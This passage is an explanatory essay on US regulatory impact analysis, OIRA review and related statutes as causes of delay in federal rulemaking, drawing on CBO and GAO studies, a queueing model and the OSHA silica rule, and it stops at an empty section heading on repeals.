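# Regulatory impact analysis as a cause of delay in rule-making, and how regulated firms can use that delay

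## The steps of making a rule and the analyses they require

A regulatory impact analysis (RIA) is the document in which a government agency states the problem that a planned rule should solve, the alternatives, and the costs and benefits it expects. In the United States, most agencies must write one before they issue a rule with large economic effects. A White House office reviews the analysis, the public can comment on it, and a court may examine it later. This process is meant to keep agencies from issuing rules that do more harm than good, but it takes time, and until it ends, the firms that the agency means to regulate carry on as before. Lawyers, economists and former officials have argued since the 1980s about how much these procedures slow American rulemaking. The answer now matters for AI companies too, because a federal agency would normally have to follow the same steps to regulate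 them.

### Statutes, rules and technical standards

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A rule is a binding requirement that an agency issues under a power that a statute gives it. In the Clean Water Act, for example, Congress called for the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" where power plants draw in cooling water, which kills fish. That phrase does not specify what plants must do, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to write rules that did. It also had to decide whether to consider cost, which the provision does not mention. In 2009 the Supreme Court accepted that the EPA could weigh costs against benefits. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) cites the case as a landmark. Graham and Noe both worked with the EPA on the rule while serving in the White House.

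A technical standard is a document that describes how to build, measure or test something. Experts write it, usually in a private or semi-public body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Nobody has to follow it until a statute, rule or contract makes it binding.

The duty to write an RIA applies only to rules. Congress does not need one to pass a statute, and a standards body does not need one to publish a standard. So if a statute binds firms directly, without a rule (a self-executing duty), the steps below do not apply.

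### From first draft to effective date

A major rule starts as an entry in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of planned rules. Starting with the regulatory plans for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), bars an agency from issuing a rule that is missing from the latest agenda unless another law requires the rule or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, approves it in writing. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns for less regulation, records that the spring 2025 agenda was months late and that no autumn edition followed. The next one appeared in July 2026. An agency with an idea for a new rule in late 2025 therefore had to wait or ask the OMB director for approval.

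Agency staff then draft the rule and its RIA, and the agency asks the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB, whether the rule is "significant". Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, written as OIRA's acting head, promises a decision or a follow-up within ten business days. There are four grounds for calling a rule significant:

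- It may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm a sector, jobs, competition, public health, the environment or state and local governments.
- It may conflict with another agency's actions.
- It may materially change the budgetary effect of grants, fees, loans or entitlements.
- It may raise novel legal or policy issues.

The last ground has no dollar figure in it, so a cheap rule on an unfamiliar subject can still end up at OIRA.

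OIRA circulates a significant draft rule to other departments and White House offices and passes their objections back to the agency. Disputes that staff cannot settle go to more senior officials, and in rare cases to the President. OIRA completed 554 reviews in 2024, according to *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

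After this first review, the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies act, sets no minimum comment period, though Executive Order 12866 calls for at least 60 days in most cases. The agency must then answer the important comments in writing. If a company shows that the agency got a cost wrong, staff redo that part of the analysis. If the agency changes the rule a great deal in response to comments, it may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

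The agency sends the final rule and final RIA to OIRA for a second review, then publishes them. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The wait is at least 60 days for a "major" rule, which the Congressional Review Act of 1996 defines by a similar $100 million test. The Act also lets Congress cancel a rule by a joint resolution that the President signs, and the agency may not reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form without new legislation. Graham and Noe count 42 such cancellations up to 4 February 2026, 22 of them in about the first year of President Trump's second term.

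Opponents can sue once the agency issues the final rule. A lawsuit alone does not suspend the rule, but the court can suspend it during the case by granting a stay.

Repealing a rule normally takes the same steps as making one, because a repeal is also a rule. But according to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), OMB told agencies to skip notice and comment when they repeal "facially unlawful" rules, a category it interprets broadly. An agency may therefore be able to repeal a rule much faster than it could write one.

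### What an RIA contains

An RIA begins with the problem the rule is meant to solve. Under Executive Order 12866, agencies should regulate only when a law requires it, when a law needs interpreting, or when there is a compelling public need, such as a failure of private markets. The agency has to explain what goes wrong without the rule and why buyers and sellers will not fix it themselves. It should also check whether an existing rule helped cause the problem.

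The *baseline* is the agency's forecast of the world without the rule. The agency measures every cost and benefit in the RIA as a difference from that forecast, so the estimates depend heavily on it. If most firms already do what the rule would require, its costs and benefits will both be small. In an industry that changes quickly, a baseline from the proposal stage may be out of date by the time the agency issues the final rule.

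The *alternatives* include a stricter version of the rule, a looser one, later compliance dates and no rule. Under the policy Clark describes, agencies should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise.

Costs include equipment, staff, record-keeping, higher prices and products that firms withdraw. Benefits include preventing deaths, injuries and losses. The agency puts money values on costs and benefits where it can, and describes the rest in words.

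*Discounting* converts future sums into present ones. If a rule has benefits *B* and costs *C* in year *t*, and the yearly discount rate is *r*, its net present value is

NPV = Σ (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t

The choice of discount rate can decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. For example, a rule might cost $50 million today and prevent $100 million of damage 30 years from now. At 2%, the benefit is worth about $55 million today, so the rule passes. At 3%, the benefit is worth about $41 million, and at 7% about $13 million, so the rule fails at both rates.

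Finally, the agency has to deal with *uncertainty*. Sometimes it can give a range or rerun the calculation with different assumptions. Where it has no good estimate of a benefit, it can ask how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. A rule that costs $100 million a year and guards against a $10 billion accident breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point. The agency still has to argue that the rule reduces the risk by at least that much, but it does not need a precise forecast.

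### Where the duties come from

The main duty to analyze rules comes from presidential orders. In 1971 the Nixon White House was asking agencies to compare the costs and benefits of alternatives. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required RIAs for major rules and, where the law allowed, required that benefits outweigh costs. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, still in force, which requires that benefits "justify" costs. Under that order every significant rule needs some assessment, but only those significant on the first of the four grounds above, which officials call economically significant, need the full RIA.

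These orders govern relations inside the executive branch, so a firm cannot sue merely because an agency neglected one, though it can challenge the agency's reasoning under the Administrative Procedure Act. Several statutes add other duties, which an agency usually handles alongside the RIA.

| Source | When it applies | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12866 (1993) | Significant rules; full RIA at $100 million a year or material harm | Submit the rule to OIRA with an assessment of costs and benefits |
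| Regulatory Flexibility Act (1980) | Significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses or other small bodies | Analyse that impact and ways to reduce it, at both the proposed and final stages |
| Paperwork Reduction Act (1980) | The same request for information to ten or more people or firms | Estimate the burden, take comments and get OIRA's approval |
| Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (1995) | Spending by state, local and tribal governments, or by the private sector, of $100 million in a year in 1995 money (now over $180 million) | Write a statement of costs and benefits; choose the least burdensome option or explain why not |

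Some of these requirements can apply even when a rule affects only a few companies. A rule that made a dozen companies file the same safety report would come under the Paperwork Reduction Act, whatever the rule cost.

The method for the RIA itself comes from Circular A-4, a manual that OMB first issued in 2003 with standard discount rates of 3% and 7%. The Biden administration rewrote it in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists features of the new version, including a default discount rate of 2%, the option of giving more weight to effects on poorer people, and a recommendation to count effects worldwide. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 version.

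The European Commission and California also require impact analyses. The Commission writes an impact assessment when it expects a proposal to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft. The Commission sets no monetary threshold, and its assessments cover proposed legislation as well as rules under existing law. In California, an agency must write a standardized regulatory impact assessment when it expects a regulation's economic impact to exceed $50 million in any twelve-month period, and the state's Department of Finance comments on it. The agency normally has one year from publishing its proposal to send the finished regulation to the Office of Administrative Law, which checks that it is lawful and clear.

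### The thresholds in 2026

The $100 million threshold dates from President Carter's order of 1978. Consumer prices have risen about fivefold since then, so it now covers much smaller rules. President Biden raised it to $200 million in April 2023, in Executive Order 14094, and tied it to economic growth. Revesz defended the change in *Managing Regulatory Review in the Biden Administration*, a 2024 lecture he gave while running OIRA, arguing that rigorous analysis takes agency resources and should go where it can most improve a decision. Graham and Noe question whether analysing rules in the $100 million to $200 million band costs more than it is worth, and they object that Revesz assumed the answer without doing the analysis. Their complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the old threshold, which has stayed in place for decades largely through inertia.

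President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which restored the $100 million threshold, according to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*. OIRA's public list of pending rules, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), still used that figure on 19 July 2026.

Two other orders have added to the process. The first is Executive Order 14215 of February 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). It brought independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, under OIRA review. Congress had given these agencies some independence from the President, and earlier orders had left them out. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy stays exempt. Clark gave the agencies until 21 April 2025 to comply. Their plans appeared in the Unified Agenda for the first time after a Supreme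 Court ruling of 29 June 2026 widened the President's power to remove the agencies' heads, according to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Aims to Eliminate a Record Number of Regulations* (2026).

The second is Executive Order 14192 of January 2025, the ten-for-one order. Unless the law forbids it, an agency that proposes a new rule must name at least ten existing ones for repeal, and savings from repeals must offset the new rule's costs. From fiscal year 2026, OMB also sets each agency a yearly limit on regulatory costs, which the agency may exceed only if a law requires it or OMB's director agrees in writing. Rules on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions are exempt, and the director can exempt others. A White House official expected the government to meet the ten-for-one goal this year, according to The Spokesman-Review's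 *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*, but a full count would not be possible until the fiscal year ended in September.

Under Executive Order 12866, an agency can issue a costly new rule if the benefits justify the cost. The ten-for-one order requires the agency to offset the rule's estimated cost however large the benefits are, and the agency may have to complete several repeals to issue one rule.

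### Three things that people call delay

The simplest kind of delay is *calendar time*, the months or years between the start of work on a rule and the day it takes effect. Published dates show only part of this time, because the agency drafts the rule and the first RIA before it publishes a proposal. A study that measures from the proposal therefore misses much of the analytical work.

*Staff time taken from other rules* does not show in those dates. Suppose an agency has six economists and puts five of them on one RIA to meet a deadline. That rule comes out on time, but the agency's other rules wait, and nothing in their files shows that the first rule delayed them.

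Other rules are *never begun*. An agency that expects years of analysis and litigation may decide not to start a rule, or may issue non-binding guidance instead. Because such a rule has no start date or file, researchers can only infer that it is missing, for instance by comparing agencies or periods with different procedures, and the inference is open to dispute.

People who argue about delay often mean different kinds of delay. Revesz said in his lecture that central review "saves time" by settling disputes between agencies, and that rigorous analysis imposes costs on agencies. Both claims can be true because the first is mainly about how long rule-making takes and the second is mainly about staff.

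Delay can also lead to a rule's withdrawal. In November 2022 the Biden administration proposed that large federal contractors disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. It had not finished the rule when Democrats lost the 2024 presidential election, and it withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Graham and Noe suspect that some of the rules withdrawn in those weeks would have had trouble in court or in Congress anyway, so procedure may not be why this one failed. But an agency that has not finished a rule by the end of a presidency can lose it entirely, so a few months of delay near that date may be worth far more to a firm that opposes the rule than the same delay earlier.

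## How producing the analysis uses an agency's time and staff

An agency's economists have to know how the regulated firms operate now before they can estimate what a rule will do. Some agencies already have that information and others spend years collecting it, which is one reason an RIA can take six weeks or more than ten years. Johnson and Muehlmann (1997) found both extremes in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, their survey of 85 RIAs for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress. The other main source is *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, looked at 58 rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA's rules are binding, though it calls them "standards".

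### The tasks

Agencies usually establish the baseline first, and some start with much more information than others. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes safety rules for cars, keeps a database of accidents and can test new safety features on crash dummies. Its RIAs took a median of about three months. The EPA often starts with much less information. For a rule on waste from metal products and machinery, it had to identify the processes and wastes in 14 industry sectors, and the proposal took about four years. GAO found a similar contrast between mines and other workplaces. Federal inspectors must visit every mine at least twice a year, so the mine safety agency knows how mines work. OSHA covers more than eight million workplaces and can inspect only a fraction of them each year.

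If nobody has the information, the agency can survey firms, but surveying ten or more requires clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which involves two rounds of public comment. OSHA officials said that it takes at least a year to develop a survey and get it approved before the questionnaires can go out. Surveying only a sample of firms reduces the work that follows, but the agency still needs clearance. For a rule on the pulp and paper industry, the EPA surveyed about 200 of the industry's 10,000 to 15,000 plants.

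Some cost figures are available only from firms. OSHA has to show that employers in each industry can meet a rule technically and afford to do so, so its staff or contractors visit workplaces whose owners volunteer. OSHA prefers this to using its inspection powers because employers are less open during an inspection. The visits are slow because measuring a chemical in the air can mean taking samples all day. Firms also have a reason to overstate the figures they supply, since they will have to pay for the rule. And one firm's costs may be a poor guide to another's. Refineries differ so much that the EPA's RIA for a cleaner-gasoline rule took six years and cost about $4.9 million.

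Benefits can be even harder to estimate. Economists first need a risk assessment, an estimate of how much harm a hazard causes and how much of it the rule would prevent. The benefits of a car safety rule start to appear within five to ten years, while a rule against a cause of cancer may take 30 or 40 years to prevent its first cases. The EPA may have to model how a contaminant behaves in soil, air and water. Other agencies' work can help. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, had already studied dust control when OSHA worked on its silica rule, and OSHA officials thought that sharing risk assessments could save several months per rule.

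Outside scientists may then have to review the work. Under OMB guidelines from 2005, OSHA needs a peer review of the science behind any rule with an expected impact above $500 million, and of any novel or controversial scientific assessment.

OSHA, the EPA and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must consult a panel of small-business representatives before they publish a proposed rule that would have a significant impact on many small businesses. OSHA officials estimated that this adds about eight months, and they complained that it duplicates the public hearings they hold later.

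Staff may have to do much of this again if the rule or the law changes. The EPA began work in 1983 on a rule requiring carmakers to fit equipment to capture fuel vapor, and published a cost-benefit analysis in 1984. It had to do more studies after receiving comments on that analysis and on its 1987 proposal. It then stopped to wait for Congress, which told it in 1990 to go ahead. In 1992 the EPA announced that it would drop the rule over safety concerns, but a court overturned that decision in 1993, and the final rule came out in January 1994. Johnson and Muehlmann put the cost of the analysis at about $4.4 million. The RIA did not cause all of the delay, since the EPA spent some of those years waiting for Congress and arguing over whether to have a rule at all.

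Adding up the time for each task would exaggerate the total because some tasks overlap. In *Statement of Robert L. Glicksman*, Glicksman (2013), a law professor, told Congress that an agency needs 12 to 36 months to develop a proposal and another 12 to review comments and write the final justification. He thought small-business panels, paperwork clearance, advisory committees and hearings could together add 6 to 12 months. These are informed estimates rather than measurements, and he was arguing against bills that would have required more analysis.

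### What RIAs cost in the CBO survey

The 85 RIAs came from four agencies and mostly dated from 1990 to 1996. Their average cost was about $570,000 in 1995 dollars, or roughly $1.2 million at today's prices. A few very expensive analyses pulled the average well above the median, which was about $270,000. Individual RIAs cost between $14,000 and $6.1 million.

| Agency or office | RIAs | Median cost (1995 dollars) | Average cost (1995 dollars) | Time taken |
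|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 7 | $57,000 | $112,000 | 6 weeks to 9 months |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 6 | $251,000 | $245,000 | 7 months to 1 year |
| Coast Guard | 7 | $361,000 | $497,000 | 1 to 6 years |
| EPA, water | 23 | $230,000 | $396,000 | 1 to 7 years |
| EPA, air | 25 | $259,000 | $683,000 | 9 months to 12 years |
| EPA, solid waste | 17 | $554,000 | $989,000 | 4 months to almost 10 years |

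The most expensive RIA was for a rule on cleaning up hazardous waste at more than 5,000 working sites. The EPA had already published one analysis, for about $754,000, but OMB would not approve the rule without a more extensive one. The EPA then brought in panels of experts for weeks at a time, studied about 80 sites in depth, valued nearby property and used surveys to put a price on a cleaner environment. It was still working on the analysis in 1997.

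An RIA costs less when the regulated firms agree with the rule. The EPA spent only about $100,000 analyzing a rule that carmakers wanted because it would let them sell low-emission cars, built for California, in the rest of the country. Officials also said that they put more effort into rules that would cost the economy more, partly so that the rules would survive a lawsuit.

The average RIA costs only about 0.6% of the annual economic effect of a $100 million rule. Time is the larger burden. RIAs in the survey took 2.7 years on average, with a median of 2.25 years.

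The average RIA took 2.7 years but used only 2.2 staff-years inside the agency, the equivalent of less than one full-time employee. Contractors did a lot of the work at the EPA and the Coast Guard, so the true effort was greater. Even so, the low staffing suggests that agencies often spend time waiting for data, comments or a decision. Hiring more economists would shorten the work but would do little to reduce those waits.

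The survey's weaknesses mostly lead it to understate what RIAs cost. Agencies did not keep time sheets, so the staff figures rest largely on managers' memories. The costs leave out risk assessments and engineering studies, even when the RIA could not have been done without them. Three-quarters of the sample came from the EPA, whose rules are often technically difficult, so the averages may be too high for government as a whole. The figures are also 30 years old. Congress created the small-business panels only in 1996, and the peer-review guidelines came later, so the same rule would probably need more work today, although better data and computers may offset some of the increase.

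### What GAO found at OSHA

OSHA took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, to finish each of the 58 rules it issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO counted from the first public sign of each rule to the final version. The slowest rule, on scaffolds, took 19 years. On average, only 39 of the 93 months came after OSHA proposed the rule.

The fastest rule, which set exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once, took 15 months. A court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at the existing limit.

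Officials and outside experts attributed the slow pace to procedural requirements added since 1980, changes in the agency's priorities, and a stricter standard of court review than most agencies face. New political appointees, who typically stay for about three years, often want different rules than their predecessors did. These are informed opinions, and GAO did not measure how many months each cause added.

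In GAO's figures, the average time OSHA took to finish a rule did not rise steadily as requirements accumulated. It was 70 months for rules finished in the 1980s, 118 for those finished in the 1990s, and 91 for those finished in the 2000s. But OSHA finished only 10 rules in the 2000s, down from 23 in the 1990s. It may have been avoiding difficult rules, or its leaders may have wanted fewer rules, and either would change the average.

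It is also hard to say how much of the 93 months was due to the RIA. The Supreme Court has read OSHA's own statute as requiring proof that a rule is feasible and addresses a significant risk, so OSHA would have to do most of the research for that proof even if no President had ever asked for a cost-benefit analysis. Moran, the GAO official responsible for the report, said that in some cases GAO could not tell why OSHA took so long, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. In Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, she gave the scaffold rule as an example of a delay whose reasons nobody had written down.

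Deadlines seem to speed up rule-making. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 rules, and those took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. Congress had also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines do not account for all of the difference.

### The people who do the work

In the mid-1990s the offices that wrote RIAs were often small. NHTSA's had about six people, the Coast Guard's seven, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 12 and OSHA's about 25. The EPA, by contrast, told Congress in 1995 that it spent roughly $120 million a year on risk assessments and cost-benefit analyses, including the work of 690 employees.

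One urgent rule can occupy most of a small office's analysts. After several small commuter planes crashed, the Secretary of Transportation promised a new safety rule within a year, and the FAA put ten of its 12 analysts on it for that year. The analysis cost about $960,000, more than any of the agency's RIAs in the survey, although the rule would cost the economy only about $21 million in its most expensive year. OSHA also shifted staff to a single rule in the late 1990s, to finish an ergonomics rule meant to prevent injuries to muscles and joints. A typical OSHA rule has a team of five, but this one took nearly 50 full-time staff, half of the office's economists and seven or eight lawyers. Experts and officials told GAO that several other rules got less attention as a result. OSHA published the final rule a year after the proposal, and Congress cancelled it four months later.

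Independent agencies have less practice at this work, and since 2025 they too have had to send their significant rules to OIRA. In *Why and How Independent Agencies Should Conduct Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Ellig (2018) found that few of them had developed the capacity to write full RIAs, and that many of their analyses did not put a dollar value on benefits or on costs other than paperwork. One exception was the Securities and Exchange Commission, which more than doubled its number of financial economists with doctorates after it lost several court cases over weak economic analysis. The quality of its analysis improved.

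Many agencies have been shrinking. Nearly 378,000 people left the major federal agencies in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to a GAO summary in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Most of those agencies lost more than 10% of their staff, and several lost more than 30%. Bravender (2026) reported in *Year-end data reveals extent of Trump's agency purges* that the large energy and environmental agencies shrank by about 16%. Regulatory impact analyses also depend on scientific studies, and the American Institute of Physics found that science agencies lost more jobs in a year than in the previous two decades.

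These totals cover all employees, so they do not show how many regulatory economists left. Some offices are hiring. The Labor Department unit that oversees workplace retirement and health plans advertised several economist jobs, partly for regulatory work, according to PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Posts Economist Jobs, Even as Federal Workforce Shrinks*. But unless almost all agencies spared their economists, there are now fewer people for this work than in 2024.

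### How a modest new requirement creates a queue

Extra analysis for one rule can delay other rules. Suppose an agency has twelve analysts, who supply 144 analyst-months of work a year. If each rule needs 36 analyst-months, that is enough for four rules a year. If a new requirement raises the work for each rule to 48 analyst-months, the agency can start only three a year.

If the agency still needs four rules a year, one more joins the queue every year. After five years, five rules are waiting. At three a year, the office needs 20 months to work through them, so a new rule waits 20 months before anyone starts on it. In general, if an agency needs *n* rules a year and can analyse only *c*, the wait after *T* years is

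wait = T × (n − c) / c

Waiting in the queue delays rules more than the extra work does. If three analysts handle each rule, the new requirement lengthens a regulatory impact analysis (RIA) from 12 months to 16. A researcher who compared RIAs from before and after the change would find the four added months but could easily miss the 20 months spent in the queue.

Losing three of its twelve analysts would have the same effect on the office as the new requirement, reducing its output to three rules a year. If a 16% cut fell evenly on the analysts, the office could do about 3.4 rules a year, and the wait after five years would be about 11 months. With both the cut and the new requirement, the wait would be almost three years. An agency that wants fewer new rules will have a shorter queue, but if it must repeal old rules to make room for new ones, the repeals need analysts too.

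In practice, agencies can hire contractors, who accounted for about two-thirds of RIA costs at the EPA and the Coast Guard. An agency with money but too few economists can therefore make up part of the shortage, but not all of it. The EPA limits the policy judgments that contractors may make, and its staff have to work closely with them while they draft the analysis.

Rules can also share an analysis. In the 1990s the EPA had three drinking-water rules under one contract, and some of the work served more than one rule. The second rule in such a group may need far fewer than 36 analyst-months. The law limits how much rules can share. When a court reviewed OSHA's air-contaminants rule, it did not forbid the agency to combine hundreds of substances in one rule, but it required evidence for each.

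The example also assumes that any analyst can work on any rule and that analysts take rules in the order they arrive. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agency Economists* (2019) describes agencies that place economists in the offices that write the rules, others that keep them in a separate unit, and some that do both. Where each office has its own economists, one office can have a backlog while another has time to spare. Agencies also move important rules up the queue, as the FAA and OSHA did, so the rules that no senior official is pushing wait longest.

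The example is least accurate when officials choose the rule before asking for the analysis. Economists can then write up the decision while lawyers draft the text, and the RIA may cause little delay. Ellig urges agencies to do the analysis before they decide, because otherwise they are choosing to act in ignorance. Some agencies do, and they may then decide not to issue a rule. The EPA's water office spent six years and about $500,000 analysing a rule on injecting certain wastes underground. The EPA never issued the rule, partly because the analysis showed it would be expensive.

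## Review by the White House and similar bodies

An agency normally cannot publish a significant rule, proposed or final, until OIRA has reviewed it. Each review usually takes two or three months. A few take years, and some of OIRA's work happens before the official review begins.

### The 90-day limit

Executive Order 12866 gives OIRA 90 days to review a rule, starting from the day the agency formally submits it. In that time OIRA's staff meet companies and campaign groups that want to discuss it. The agency may change the rule or do more analysis in response to OIRA's questions and other departments' objections.

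The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, quotes the order's terms for extensions in *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013). OMB's director can extend a review once, by up to 30 days. The head of the agency writing the rule can also ask for more time, and the wording sets no limit on the length of that extension. In *CPR Scholars*, law professors from the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors stronger regulation, rejected that reading and argued that no review may last more than 120 days, whoever asks for the extra time.

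Missing the deadline has few consequences for OIRA. Formally, an agency may publish its rule once the review period ends. But the President can dismiss the heads of most agencies, and few heads would publish a rule over the objections of the President's staff. Outsiders also cannot enforce the 90-day limit in court.

A review can end in several ways, which Ballotpedia counts from OIRA's records:

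| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared with changes | 486 | 325 |
| Cleared without changes | 24 | 23 |
| Withdrawn by the agency | 16 | 86 |
| Returned to the agency | 0 | 0 |
| Statutory or judicial deadline | 28 | 15 |
| Sent improperly | – | 1 |
| Total | 554 | 450 |

"Cleared with changes" covers anything from a corrected sentence to a rewritten rule, so the table does not show how much OIRA altered. Agencies made 71 of the 86 withdrawals in January 2025, when the presidency changed hands. They also withdrew 67 rules in January 2021, probably for the same reason.

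OIRA returned no rules between the start of 2017 and January 2026. When it returns a rule, it has to explain its objections in a letter. It can avoid writing the letter by keeping the rule under review or by persuading the agency to withdraw it.

### Review before the clock starts

OIRA's staff often work on a draft before the agency formally submits it. OIRA has claimed that it can influence rules most in this informal period, according to GAO (2003). OIRA also held that agencies need only document the changes they make during formal review, which is sometimes very short.

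The best evidence on informal review is Copeland's (2013) study for ACUS, *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*. Copeland interviewed senior officials from 11 departments and agencies, who spoke anonymously. The Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* reports that some told him they needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule, and that OIRA sometimes gave it only if they accepted every change it wanted. Delays of several months were common, and one lasted more than a year. Even rules with deadlines set by Congress or a court had to wait. OIRA then cleared some economically significant rules within a day or two of submission, so its staff had almost certainly seen them before.

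If OIRA informally discusses a draft with an agency for ten months and clears it five days after formal submission, the official record will show a five-day review. Some of those ten months may not be delay, because the agency can work on other parts of the rule in the meantime and would have had to answer OIRA's objections eventually. But OIRA does not publish when informal review begins, so researchers cannot measure how long it lasts.

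ACUS nevertheless wants agencies and OIRA to talk before submission, because this may settle disputes sooner. The Center for Progressive Reform doubts that early talks shorten the formal review, and objects that the public cannot see what OIRA changed. It also opposes "stopping the clock" while an agency answers OIRA's questions, because OIRA could then keep asking for more analysis without ever missing its deadline.

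### How long reviews take

The average formal review took about 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. The share of reviews that took more than six months rose from under 2% before 2012 to nearly 30% in the first half of 2013, when 27 reviews took more than a year.

Agency officials said reviews were delayed because some White House staff did not want to issue costly or controversial rules before the 2012 election, other departments took longer to comment, and OIRA was reluctant to return rules it did not like. Former OIRA officials also pointed to cuts in its staff. Copeland's interviewees also complained about requests for extra data and analysis. The RIA therefore accounted for some of the delay, but much of it seems to have come from politics and coordination.

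*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) tested the staffing explanation on more than 22,000 reviews and found that politics affected how long reviews took, but so did OIRA's staffing and workload. A staff shortage may therefore delay rules that nobody in the White House opposes, even those the President wants quickly.

The averages for 2012 and 2013 can be misleading, because OIRA records the length of a review only when it ends. If it finishes nine reviews in 40 days each and also clears a rule that has waited 1,000 days, the average rises from 40 days to 136, although the backlog has shrunk. Something like this was happening in 2013, when the number of unfinished reviews more than a year old fell from 51 in May to 27 in September. By March 2014 it was 21, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness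 of OIRA Reviews* (2014), but 14 of those rules had waited more than two years.

Reviews now typically take about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, which covers reviews up to the end of 2025. Ballotpedia's counts allow a rough check. In a steady queue, the average wait is the number of rules waiting divided by the rate at which OIRA finishes them. OIRA had 97 rules pending at the start of 2025 and 111 in early January 2026, an average of 104, and it finished 450 reviews in between:

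104 / 450 × 365 ≈ 84 days

This is approximate, since two counts may not represent the whole year and the many withdrawals in January 2025 make the queue look faster than it was. Still, both figures are well above the 50 days normal before 2012. In January 2026, OIRA finished 52 reviews and had 98 rules pending at the end of the month.

Two reviews of two and a half months each add about five months to a rule, which is little compared with the nearly eight years that OSHA took on average. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, puts formal OIRA review at 5.8% of the total time for economically significant rules. Counting informal review would raise that share by an unknown amount. OIRA is therefore a small part of the delay for most rules, but an agency cannot know in advance whether its rule will be an exception.

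### The silica rule

OSHA's rule on silica was an exception. Silica is a dust that workers breathe in when they cut or grind stone and concrete. The dust can scar the lungs and cause cancer. OIRA kept the draft proposal for more than two and a half years, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Weak Tea and Wide of the Mark*. The review ran from 2011 to 2013, and OSHA issued the final rule in 2016.

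The review took two and a half years, more than seven times the 120 days that critics regard as the legal maximum and about a third of the average time OSHA needed for an entire rule. The public could not comment on the proposal until OSHA published it, so the review also delayed every later step. In the meantime, employers could continue under the old exposure limits.

It is unclear how much of this delay was due to the analysis. According to the Center for Effective Government, a Washington Post report included silica among the rules that the White House held back before the 2012 election. If that report is right, a better RIA would not have got the rule out much sooner. Both groups campaigned against OIRA's delays, though, and the length of the review does not show what OIRA and OSHA disagreed about.

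### The argument over OIRA

Critics object to OIRA's power as well as its slowness. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who led the EPA's policy office early in the Obama administration, has argued that central review moves decisions to the White House from the agencies that Congress chose to make them. Steinzor (2012), then president of the Center for Progressive Reform, proposed ending White House review of individual rules. She thought the President could control agencies well enough through the people he appoints to run them.

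The center later made a milder proposal, that OIRA concentrate on economically significant rules, which made up only 98 of the 450 reviews in 2025. Dropping the other 352 would save a less than proportionate amount of time, because costly rules take more work to review. OIRA would also no longer catch low-cost rules that conflict with another agency's.

Sunstein (2013), who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends the office in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*. He argues that its staff spend much of their time helping agencies deal with other departments' concerns, and that costs and benefits are not the main issue in most reviews. Revesz likewise denies that central review is "a force for delay". The White House had seven policy offices in 1981 and 15 by 2024, and he thinks that without OIRA an agency would find it much harder to get a single answer from them. Graham and Noe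 agree, and add that an agency devoted to its own mission can overlook the harm its rules do elsewhere.

Revesz is probably right that somebody has to settle these disputes. But involving more offices also means more people can object to a rule, and officials gave slow comments from other offices as one reason for the delays of 2012 and 2013. Review times cannot show whether OIRA saves time overall, because nobody knows how long the same disputes would have lasted without it. The defense is also weaker for a review that lasts two years than for a typical one, because by then OIRA could have returned the rule and explained why.

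### Faster review for repeals

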